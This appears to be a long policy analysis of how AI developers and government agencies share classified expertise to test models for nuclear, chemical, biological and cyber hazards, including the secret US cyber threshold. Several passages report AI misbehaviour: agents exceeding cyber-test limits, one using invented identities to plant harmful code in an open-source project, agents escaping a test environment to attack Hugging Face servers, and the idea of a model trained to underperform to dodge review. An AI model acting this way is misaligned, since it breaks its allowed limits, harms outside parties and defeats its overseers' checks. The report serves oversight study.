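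Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argued that NNSA's testing could easily be inconclusive. If Claude's training data contained no sensitive nuclear material, the model might give no dangerous answers whatever the testers asked, so a lack of such answers would not show that they had asked the right questions. She thought a classifier built on such a result and on common nuclear knowledge would be quite inadequate.

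She also accused Anthropic of assuming, without evidence, that its models would acquire nuclear weapons capabilities without further training. And she questioned whether largely unregulated companies should have access to sensitive national security data.

Anthropic replied that much of its safety work prepares for future risks, and that the classifier is an example. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group founded by scientists from the atomic bomb project, was not very worried about the models of the time. He still thought it prudent to prepare, since nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years. But he wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risks it had in mind.

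These replies reasonably support building a classifier early, but they do not address Khlaaf's point about the testing. If the models of 2024 gave few dangerous answers, those answers were a poor guide to what a more capable model might reveal. Her criticism of the classifier is less well supported, because NNSA's specialists could add a sign to the list if they knew from weapons work that it mattered, whether or not Claude had ever produced it. How much they relied on such knowledge is not public, so neither Khlaaf nor Anthropic can settle the matter for an outside reader.

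Her point about training data also has limits. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible bomb design without official secrets, so a model trained only on public text could in principle help design a bomb. Models have also improved since she spoke. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes improvements in novel mathematical and scientific reasoning.

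Anthropic's account describes no transfer of classified information to its staff. The company received a controlled list, some example prompts, comments on labels, and summary figures. That is much less than Khlaaf feared, though the list might still interest a foreign intelligence service.

### What Anthropic publishes about nuclear testing

Anthropic leaves nuclear testing entirely to NNSA. It wrote in the Opus 4.6 card, "We do not run internal evaluations for Nuclear and Radiological Risk," and said of the agency's evaluations, "We do not publish the results". The company had seemed more open to sharing in 2024, when it told Axios it planned to pass its findings to scientific laboratories and other organisations. In August 2025 it promised to share its approach to the classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build their own.

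The lack of published results leaves a gap in the card's argument. Anthropic judged that its current models fell short of its "CBRN-4" threshold, which a model would cross if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The card supports this with detailed results from biology, including trials with people and expert reviews. For nuclear weapons, the public can learn only that NNSA has tested Anthropic's models and that the results inform the company's safeguards, not whether the models passed or failed.

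Later documents contain less information about nuclear risks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, also released in February 2026, Anthropic referred readers to the Opus 4.6 card for those risks. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on chemical and biological evaluations but none on nuclear or radiological ones.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under the company's revised safety policy, covers four categories of catastrophic risk. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the others are sabotage by AI models and the automation of research. The absence of a nuclear category probably reflects a change of policy more than a new finding about nuclear risk. Anthropic says the four categories are its highest priorities, not the only risks it considers important. Still, reviewers can more easily overlook a hazard that has no heading in a company's main risk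 documents, especially when the evidence about it is secret.

### Does the partnership still exist?

The arrangement was vulnerable to politics from the start. In its 2024 article, Axios doubted whether such testing partnerships would survive the change of president.

The threat came in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that most had to stop at once, but the Pentagon had six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

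NNSA is part of the Energy Department, where the order affected more than red-teaming. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available across the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), an NNSA spokesperson said the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The spokesperson did not say whether testing Claude for nuclear risks counted as a use. Red-teaming a model requires running it, so a strict reading of the order would have ended the work.

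Relations with the government had partly recovered by the autumn. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists an 8 October commitment of $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up science. It also lists an expanded agreement with the General Services Administration, dated 27 October, that gives government partners a 40% discount on Claude. But the dispute with the Pentagon continued in court. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic asked a full federal appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling on its designation as a supply-chain risk.

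As of December 2026, neither Anthropic nor NNSA appears to have announced whether the nuclear testing continued after the president's order. The Opus 4.6 card described the testing as continuing, but Anthropic published that card before the order.

Anthropic can run the classifier without NNSA because it already has the list of indicators, but it needs the agency to find out whether the list is still adequate. NNSA wrote the indicators after testing models from 2024 and early 2025, and a more capable model could help with steps that those models could not. If the testing has stopped, Anthropic's safeguards for its newest models depend on an old list that its own staff lack the classified knowledge to update.

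## What other arrangements connect AI developers with cleared experts?

Anthropic dealt directly with the agency that held the nuclear secrets. More often, a developer gives its model to a government testing body, which brings in cleared experts from elsewhere in government. The American testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It started as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The British equivalent is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

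### How NSM-25 divided testing by field

In October 2024 President Biden set out which American agencies would test AI models for which hazards. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, put CAISI, then under its original name, in charge of voluntary testing before release, but only at the unclassified level. CAISI's tests were to cover cyberattacks, biology, chemical weapons and models that act autonomously. The memorandum assigned nuclear risks to the Energy Department.

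Classified testing went to agencies that already held the relevant secrets. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could help with offensive cyber operations. NNSA had the same deadline for tests of nuclear and radiological risks, and much more detailed instructions. It was to build facilities that could use Restricted Data and classified threat information, write automated tests and keep them up to date, and work out how to move a company's model into those facilities legally and securely.

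NNSA then had to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving the model. The agency was to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might improve its performance. Testing after extra training could partly address Khlaaf's objection about inconclusive tests, since it would show what the model could do once someone had worked to make it more dangerous.

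For chemical and biological weapons, the memorandum required only preparations for classified testing. Several agencies had 210 days to write a roadmap, and the Energy Department had 270 days to start a pilot project with suitable experts and facilities. The Department of Homeland Security was to supply threat information and help interpret results. The agencies writing the roadmap also had to consider how to prevent other countries from mistaking the tests for the development of chemical or biological weapons, which treaties ban.

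Arrangements for chemistry and biology probably started later because no single agency dominates those fields the way NNSA dominates nuclear weapons. The delay mattered less than it would have in the nuclear field because most of the science in chemistry and biology is public.

NSM-25 also created a route for findings to reach developers. An agency that tested a model had to send the results to CAISI within 30 days, as far as protecting classified information allowed. A cleared expert's finding could therefore lose detail before it reached CAISI, and CAISI's staff might not know what was missing. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, CAISI would tell the developer and pass on recommendations.

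CAISI and the Energy Department had to report to the president at least once a year on their findings and on whether their test methods were adequate. The reports on methods could have revealed hazards that the agencies were not testing for, but the memorandum did not require either agency to publish them.

### What survived in NSPM-11

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* called it outdated and blamed it for ideological mandates and dependence on single suppliers. None of these complaints concerned tests for weapons hazards, but NSM-25's replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not divide testing by field or mention CAISI or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also drops the 30-day deadlines, the duty to send results to CAISI and the annual reports.

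Voluntary cooperation with the agencies that hold classified information remains in place. The defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA had 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming exercises and help with vetting staff. But the partnerships' stated purpose is to secure American AI technology, including against rivals who copy a model by training another on its answers. An exercise that tested whether spies could steal model weights would fit this purpose without showing how users might misuse the model.

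NSPM-11 also calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security, which the government will publish "where appropriate", and for a test range if Congress funds it. Both could produce useful evidence about hazards, but the memorandum is mainly about the government's own use of AI.

The memorandum also requires agencies to end their contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for example by keeping the power to switch off a system on which the armed forces depend. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and for sharing threat intelligence, so an agency could keep testing a company's models for hazards after it had stopped buying them.

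The old division of work may continue in the new memorandum's classified annex, which was due in early September, or under powers the agencies already had. Part of it is still public. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's mandate to lead "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to coordinate with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409 created a separate review for the most capable cyber models in the same month as NSPM-11. A developer that wants a classified test for another hazard can no longer look up in NSM-25 which agency is responsible.

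### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign agreements with the American centre, CAISI. These covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

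The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, because testers learn little from a refusal about what information a model can provide. Someone who stole the weights or bypassed the safeguards could still get that information.

Cleared experts can take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members in November 2024:

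- the Defense Department, including the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce. It covers nuclear and radiological risks as well as the fields in CAISI's mandate, and its members develop tests and carry out joint red-teaming. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that it was one of the ten laboratories involved (PNNL, 2024). The taskforce therefore also gives developers an indirect link to laboratories they have no agreement with.

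Experts from these agencies may join CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. NIST has not said how much of that feedback reaches developers. If an NSA specialist recognises a secret attack method in a model's output, cleared members of the taskforce can discuss it, but the developer may receive only a general warning.

NIST says the 2026 agreements "support testing in classified environments". That wording shows only that the companies have agreed to allow such tests. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, however, reported that the models would undergo them. Without a classified environment, the taskforce's experts could not ask questions that contained secrets.

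CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased advanced models, but did not publish most of the results. The evaluations that NIST lists publicly are mainly of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though they also include joint tests with UK AISI. The Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so CAISI can test them without a company's cooperation. For models from American companies, an outside reviewer often knows only that an evaluation took place. Officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

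The findings may also go to political officials. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

One partly public product of government expertise is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked on it with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

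Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for the question, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. FedScoop's account does not suggest that Scale needed classified information to reach this useful finding about safeguards. The choice of chemistry may have reflected secret knowledge of a threat or a shortage of good chemistry tests.

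CAISI has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without seeing it. Such software could in principle let an agency ask a company's model secret questions without the company seeing the questions or the agency getting a copy of the model.

### OpenAI's biology study with Los Alamos

In July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study with OpenAI of the biological risks of AI. Los Alamos has biologists and working biology laboratories as well as weapons designers. OpenAI wanted to go beyond its earlier tests of written answers, because a person may know that an experiment requires mass spectrometry, a method of identifying molecules, but not be able to do the procedure correctly. GPT-4o, the model chosen for the study, could also process speech and images, so a beginner could show it the equipment through a camera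 and ask what had gone wrong.

A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory published a short account, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). People without expertise had worked in a real laboratory with AI guidance, learning to modify *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin and then to purify the insulin. The laboratory concluded that the findings showed ways AI could raise beginners' skills, for harmful experiments as well as useful ones.

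The account omits the number of participants, their success rate and any comparison with people who worked without AI. It supports the claim that AI can help a beginner with practical laboratory work, but a developer could not use it to estimate how much more likely an attack had become.

OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked, while Los Alamos contributed technical expertise and designed the experiments. The laboratory paid for the study from its own research programme. Nothing in the published description required classified information. Making insulin is harmless, so the participants needed no clearances and the laboratory could publish its findings.

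The drawback of a harmless substitute is that someone must judge how closely it resembles the dangerous task. A cleared expert at Los Alamos might know whether making insulin requires the same skills that attackers have lacked. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has said whether anyone made that comparison. OpenAI later mentioned the study, alongside its work with CAISI and UK AISI, when describing how it was preparing for models with greater biological capabilities.

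### Cleared staff at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI has its own cleared staff who test the models. A 2026 job advertisement for its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* role requires security clearance and then Developed Vetting, a more demanding check that typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK. Applicants do not need an existing clearance, because the institute sponsors them. The advertisement also promises closer work with the security services than ever before.

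A researcher in this post could know what worries the security services and see how a company's model behaves, without waiting for another agency to pass on a summary. Secrecy rules still limit what the researcher can tell the company.

UK AISI has close links with defence and intelligence. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute's scientists worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to assess models' dual-use scientific capabilities. According to UK AISI, its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. The director of GCHQ has also sat on the institute's advisory board.

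UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes how this expertise helps identify cyberattack hazards. Researchers work with government specialists, including the National Cyber Security Centre, to identify ways AI could lead to significant harm. They then work out which abilities a model would need for each scenario and how much skill its user would need, and build tests based on these requirements.

When it published the agenda, the institute had more than 80 automated cyber tests. It also asked cyber and AI specialists to question models at length, because automated tests often don't show how much a model can do in skilled hands. For risks from autonomous systems, it uses methods from nuclear and aviation safety, including STPA, a systematic form of hazard analysis.

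This is a much clearer public account of how secret knowledge could enter a hazard list than CAISI or NNSA has given. It describes the method but does not give the complete list. The institute says it cannot publish all its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, and it omits all details of its dual-use science work. Outsiders can therefore check its reasoning about cyberattacks better than its reasoning about biological or chemical weapons.

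Developers decide how much access UK AISI gets. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published by the institute, says that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, though it had been able to test the predecessor, Mythos 5. An arrangement with the right experts can therefore still miss a hazard if they do not get the model in time.

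### Comparing the arrangements

The table includes Anthropic's nuclear classifier project with NNSA for comparison. The secrets column shows who could bring classified knowledge to the work, whether or not they used it in a particular test.

| Arrangement | Who sees the model | Who sees the secrets | What comes back to the developer | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and NNSA | NNSA's specialists | NNSA's specialists | Risk indicators, example prompts, comments on labels and summary figures | Test figures for the classifier, but no results from testing the models |
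| CAISI's agreements with five developers | CAISI and experts from other agencies, often without safeguards | Cleared experts in TRAINS agencies | Reports of weaknesses and suggested improvements | The number of evaluations and a few results |
| Scale AI and CAISI | Scale's researchers | Government experts | Findings about models' accuracy and refusals | Overall results, but not the questions |
| OpenAI and Los Alamos | Laboratory researchers and beginners | Cleared laboratory staff, if they were involved | Findings on how beginners use AI in a laboratory | A short summary without figures |
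| UK AISI's voluntary partnerships | Institute staff, sometimes without safeguards | Cleared staff and partners in defence and intelligence | Detailed reports of weaknesses and regular technical discussions | Some methods and results, with little on dual-use science |

Government experts see much more of the developers' material than the developers see of the experts'. In every arrangement, the developer receives conclusions or tests that the experts have judged safe to release.

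### What developers changed after government findings

The best evidence that these arrangements improve safety comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's team first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a way of misleading the AI to produce an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

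UK AISI spent several months testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute early versions of the safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, and access to the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to fix product settings, improve enforcement of its policies, and retrain some of its classifiers. By the end, according to the institute, finding a general method of defeating the safeguards took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

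Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found a general method of getting past the company's classifiers. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, not just that method. It had given the testers unprotected models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores, and the teams were in daily contact at critical times.

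NIST confirmed that both companies had made security improvements because of CAISI's work. The companies chose which cases to describe, so their accounts do not show how often they rejected a finding or left a problem unfixed.

These fixes addressed weaknesses in safeguards against hazards the companies had already listed, such as biological misuse and the hijacking of an AI agent. Anthropic also credits the government teams with pointing out where its threat models (descriptions of how harm might occur) needed more evidence. This is closer to identifying hazards, but Anthropic gives no example. Neither company attributes a specific change to classified knowledge, and skilled testers without clearances might have found the same weaknesses.

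Government testers uncovered an important hazard in the summer of 2026. On 3 August, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes exceeded the limits of a cyber test. Ticong reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, using invented identities to win over its maintainer. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

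The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show how often customers would see such behaviour. Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber tests and tightening containment and monitoring. Testing without safeguards can create hazards as well as reveal them. The institute found this hazard by watching the models, which required no secret intelligence about attackers.

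A developer can also receive a government finding with too little detail to judge how serious the problem is. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter of the export controls that led the company to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic understood the concern to be a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards for certain cybersecurity tasks. It considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

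## What happens when the danger threshold itself is classified?

Since June 2026, the United States has kept secret the test it uses to decide which AI models are dangerous enough to need special handling. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose skill at cyber operations meets a classified threshold. Government experts already withheld their evidence in the arrangements with NNSA and CAISI, and under the order they also withhold the standard. A developer may therefore learn whether its model meets the threshold without learning what the threshold is.

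### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop "a classified benchmarking process", a secret set of standard tests, to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as covered.

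The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has a consulting role in the section as a whole but is not on this list. The wording is clear about who sets the threshold but less clear about who decides whether a particular model meets it, since it says only that developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out. In practice the NSA probably decides that too, because few others will know the threshold.

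The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", organisations that get a model early to strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

Under the new order, the agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It sets no minimum and, unlike NSM-25, no deadline. In a June letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took the order to mean that the NSA's director decides when sharing is appropriate.

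Section 3 also rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licences, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them to impose the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge its model's result.

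The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping a beginner grow a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might also decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find a risk. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers.

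### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal revealed a pause in CAISI's public reports. According to Gizmodo, the pause was to last while the government implemented the order. In November the centre was still not publishing.

Budd objected to the halt. He praised the NSA's expertise and shared the administration's worry about foreign theft of AI technology, but argued that publishing findings helps other researchers. CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, for example, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to allow publication where possible.

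The order did not require this halt. The NSA could keep its benchmark secret while CAISI published a report on the same model, and outsiders could compare that report with the government's decision. A developer could also cite it in a safety case. If officials feared that readers could work out the threshold from CAISI's scores, they could have withheld the cyber results and published the rest.

### Restrictions before the framework

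Officials began limiting access to models before they finished writing the framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company had made clear this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. OpenAI limited public access the next day.

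The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore some trusted partners' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, before lifting the export controls. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the United States departed from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Five senators complained about the process in an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They accepted that the security concerns might be real, but argued that customers and allies would turn to Chinese models if access to American ones could disappear without notice. They asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), a flaw the developer can fix, and a capability too dangerous to release. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and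 how a company could rebut a finding. The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

The distinction between a jailbreak and a dangerous capability is important in a hazard log because a developer can treat a jailbreak by improving its safeguards, but doing so leaves the capability in the model's weights. If an official reports only a "national security concern", the developer can't tell which problem it has and so can't choose the right treatment.

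### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Staff went over it with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Officials had also discussed open-source models, but it is not public whether the framework covers them.

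Companies outside the meeting had to decide whether to join a programme whose terms they could not read. Semafor had anticipated this problem in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told The Daily Signal that nobody understood well what would put a model "in the penalty box" (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

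In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

### The disclosure lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, but not the classified tests or threshold.

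The complaint relies partly on a remark by an unnamed White House official, who reportedly acknowledged that the material was unclassified but added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, described the 132 pages the government first produced. Officials had blacked out almost everything, so readers could learn little more than that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussion.

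In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. But on 30 October the government refused to release the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal. It lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

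- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May
- 46 pages of correspondence with AI companies about which trusted partners could use a covered model before release

The correspondence starts on 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners for a covered model while they were still settling the general rules.

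The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security, which applies to properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified some or all of the document later. In its letter, the government warned of "grave damage to national security", wording between the tests for Secret and Top Secret. It also cited exemptions for internal deliberations and for information protected by a cybersecurity law.

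Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had made his own request and told The Daily Signal that final agency decisions of this kind were "textbook public records". Protect Democracy can still make that argument in court. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's reasons as of early November.

### CAISSI's independence

While the framework remained secret, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in October that three of the civilian testing centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The NSA's director must consult both men about the threshold.

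The Associated Press's November article on the White House's request for informal reporting, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), describes a weak institution. The centre had no permanent leader, because its director had lost the job within days of being hired in April and the successor resigned after a few months. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

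Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The article gives no example of a changed finding, but without published reports, outsiders would have little chance of noticing one.

### The December encryption affair

Reports in December suggested that the government's influence over unreleased models went well beyond the order. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

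The administration asked the companies to pause this work, VandeHei reported, though it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption itself. Private talks about the matter had been going on since the summer. At the start of December the NSA publicly warned organisations to upgrade their encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected, and issued guidance on how to do it.

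On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said jointly that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect new standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked companies to pause their research. The companies' statement confirms the mathematical discovery, but the claim that the NSA asked for a pause depends on VandeHei's account.

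VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or the legal power it used. Section 3 does not authorise such rejections. Officials could have used another law, as with the export controls on Anthropic, or a company could have given way to an informal request. If the report is right, the review has sometimes worked like a licence despite the order's wording. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had already called it a de facto licensing system in October.

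In this case the developers found the hazard first, but they needed the government's help to judge how serious it was and to warn the public. Their months of silence were defensible because an early announcement could have sent attackers looking for the same weaknesses. The silence also shows how a published hazard list can mislead. If one of these companies had issued a list in September that omitted the encryption work, readers would not have known, as the company did, that the list was incomplete.

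### The case for secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. A realistic test of whether a model can match a capable state might use a software flaw that the NSA has not reported, or copy a method that a foreign intelligence service uses. Publishing the task would reveal the flaw or the method. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, as Scale AI feared with its chemistry questions.

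There are also good reasons to hide the threshold. An adversary who knew the threshold could infer what level of attack American officials consider hard to stop, and a developer could use it to train a model to fail just enough tasks to avoid review while keeping most of its hacking ability.

A secret threshold becomes less secret as officials apply it. Suppose scores ran from 0 to 100, and a company could estimate them with its own tests and choose which versions of a model to submit. Each answer of "covered" or "not covered" could then halve the range in which the threshold might lie, and seven answers could narrow it to less than one point (100/2⁷ ≈ 0.8). Real answers would reveal less, because the company's tests would only approximate the classified ones and the NSA could move the threshold. But a large developer that often submits models would still learn much more than a newcomer.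 Critics in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) say the unpublished rules may already give some companies a head start, and this knowledge would add to it.

Secrecy is much harder to justify for the procedure. Explaining how to submit a model, who decides and how to contest the result would do little to help an attacker. The names of trusted partners are more sensitive, because attackers could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to choose targets. The government could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming the partners.

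### The case against

The Protect Democracy complaint argues that secret rules prevent ordinary oversight. Congress cannot properly supervise a programme whose terms it has not seen, and courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. Companies excluded from the programme cannot learn why. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the reasoning behind each evaluation would also stay hidden.

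The complaint's most useful example for hazard identification is an incident in July 2026, when AI models in an internal OpenAI test escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the investigators published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack.

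Other developers could use these reports to add the hazard to their own lists and test for it, but they could not find out whether the government's framework tests for the same behaviour. A benchmark designed to measure how well a model attacks on instruction could easily miss a model that attacks without instructions. The NSA's reviewers may have thought of this, but if they have not, outsiders have no way to suggest the test.

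### One agency as judge and user

The NSA sets the threshold, helps run the tests and probably decides how much a developer learns. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where a single federal agency also sets national standards and crashes the cars. But that agency publishes its crash data, so a carmaker or an independent engineer can dispute the results.

The NSA also uses the kind of model it judges. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line. In August, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The voluntary review is one way for the agency to get that access.

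The agency's own interests could bias its review in different directions. It might restrict a model to keep a useful hacking tool out of other hands, or be lenient towards a company whose products it depends on. The agency also breaks codes and spies on foreign networks, so if a model found a software flaw that it was already exploiting, a full report to the developer could lead to a fix and end the agency's access. There is no public evidence that any of these interests has changed a result, but outsiders can't rule it out when the review is secret.

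Anthropic has a further reason for concern because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, Anthropic's opponent in the supply-chain case. An unfavourable NSA decision about one of Anthropic's models could look like retaliation even if it were entirely justified.

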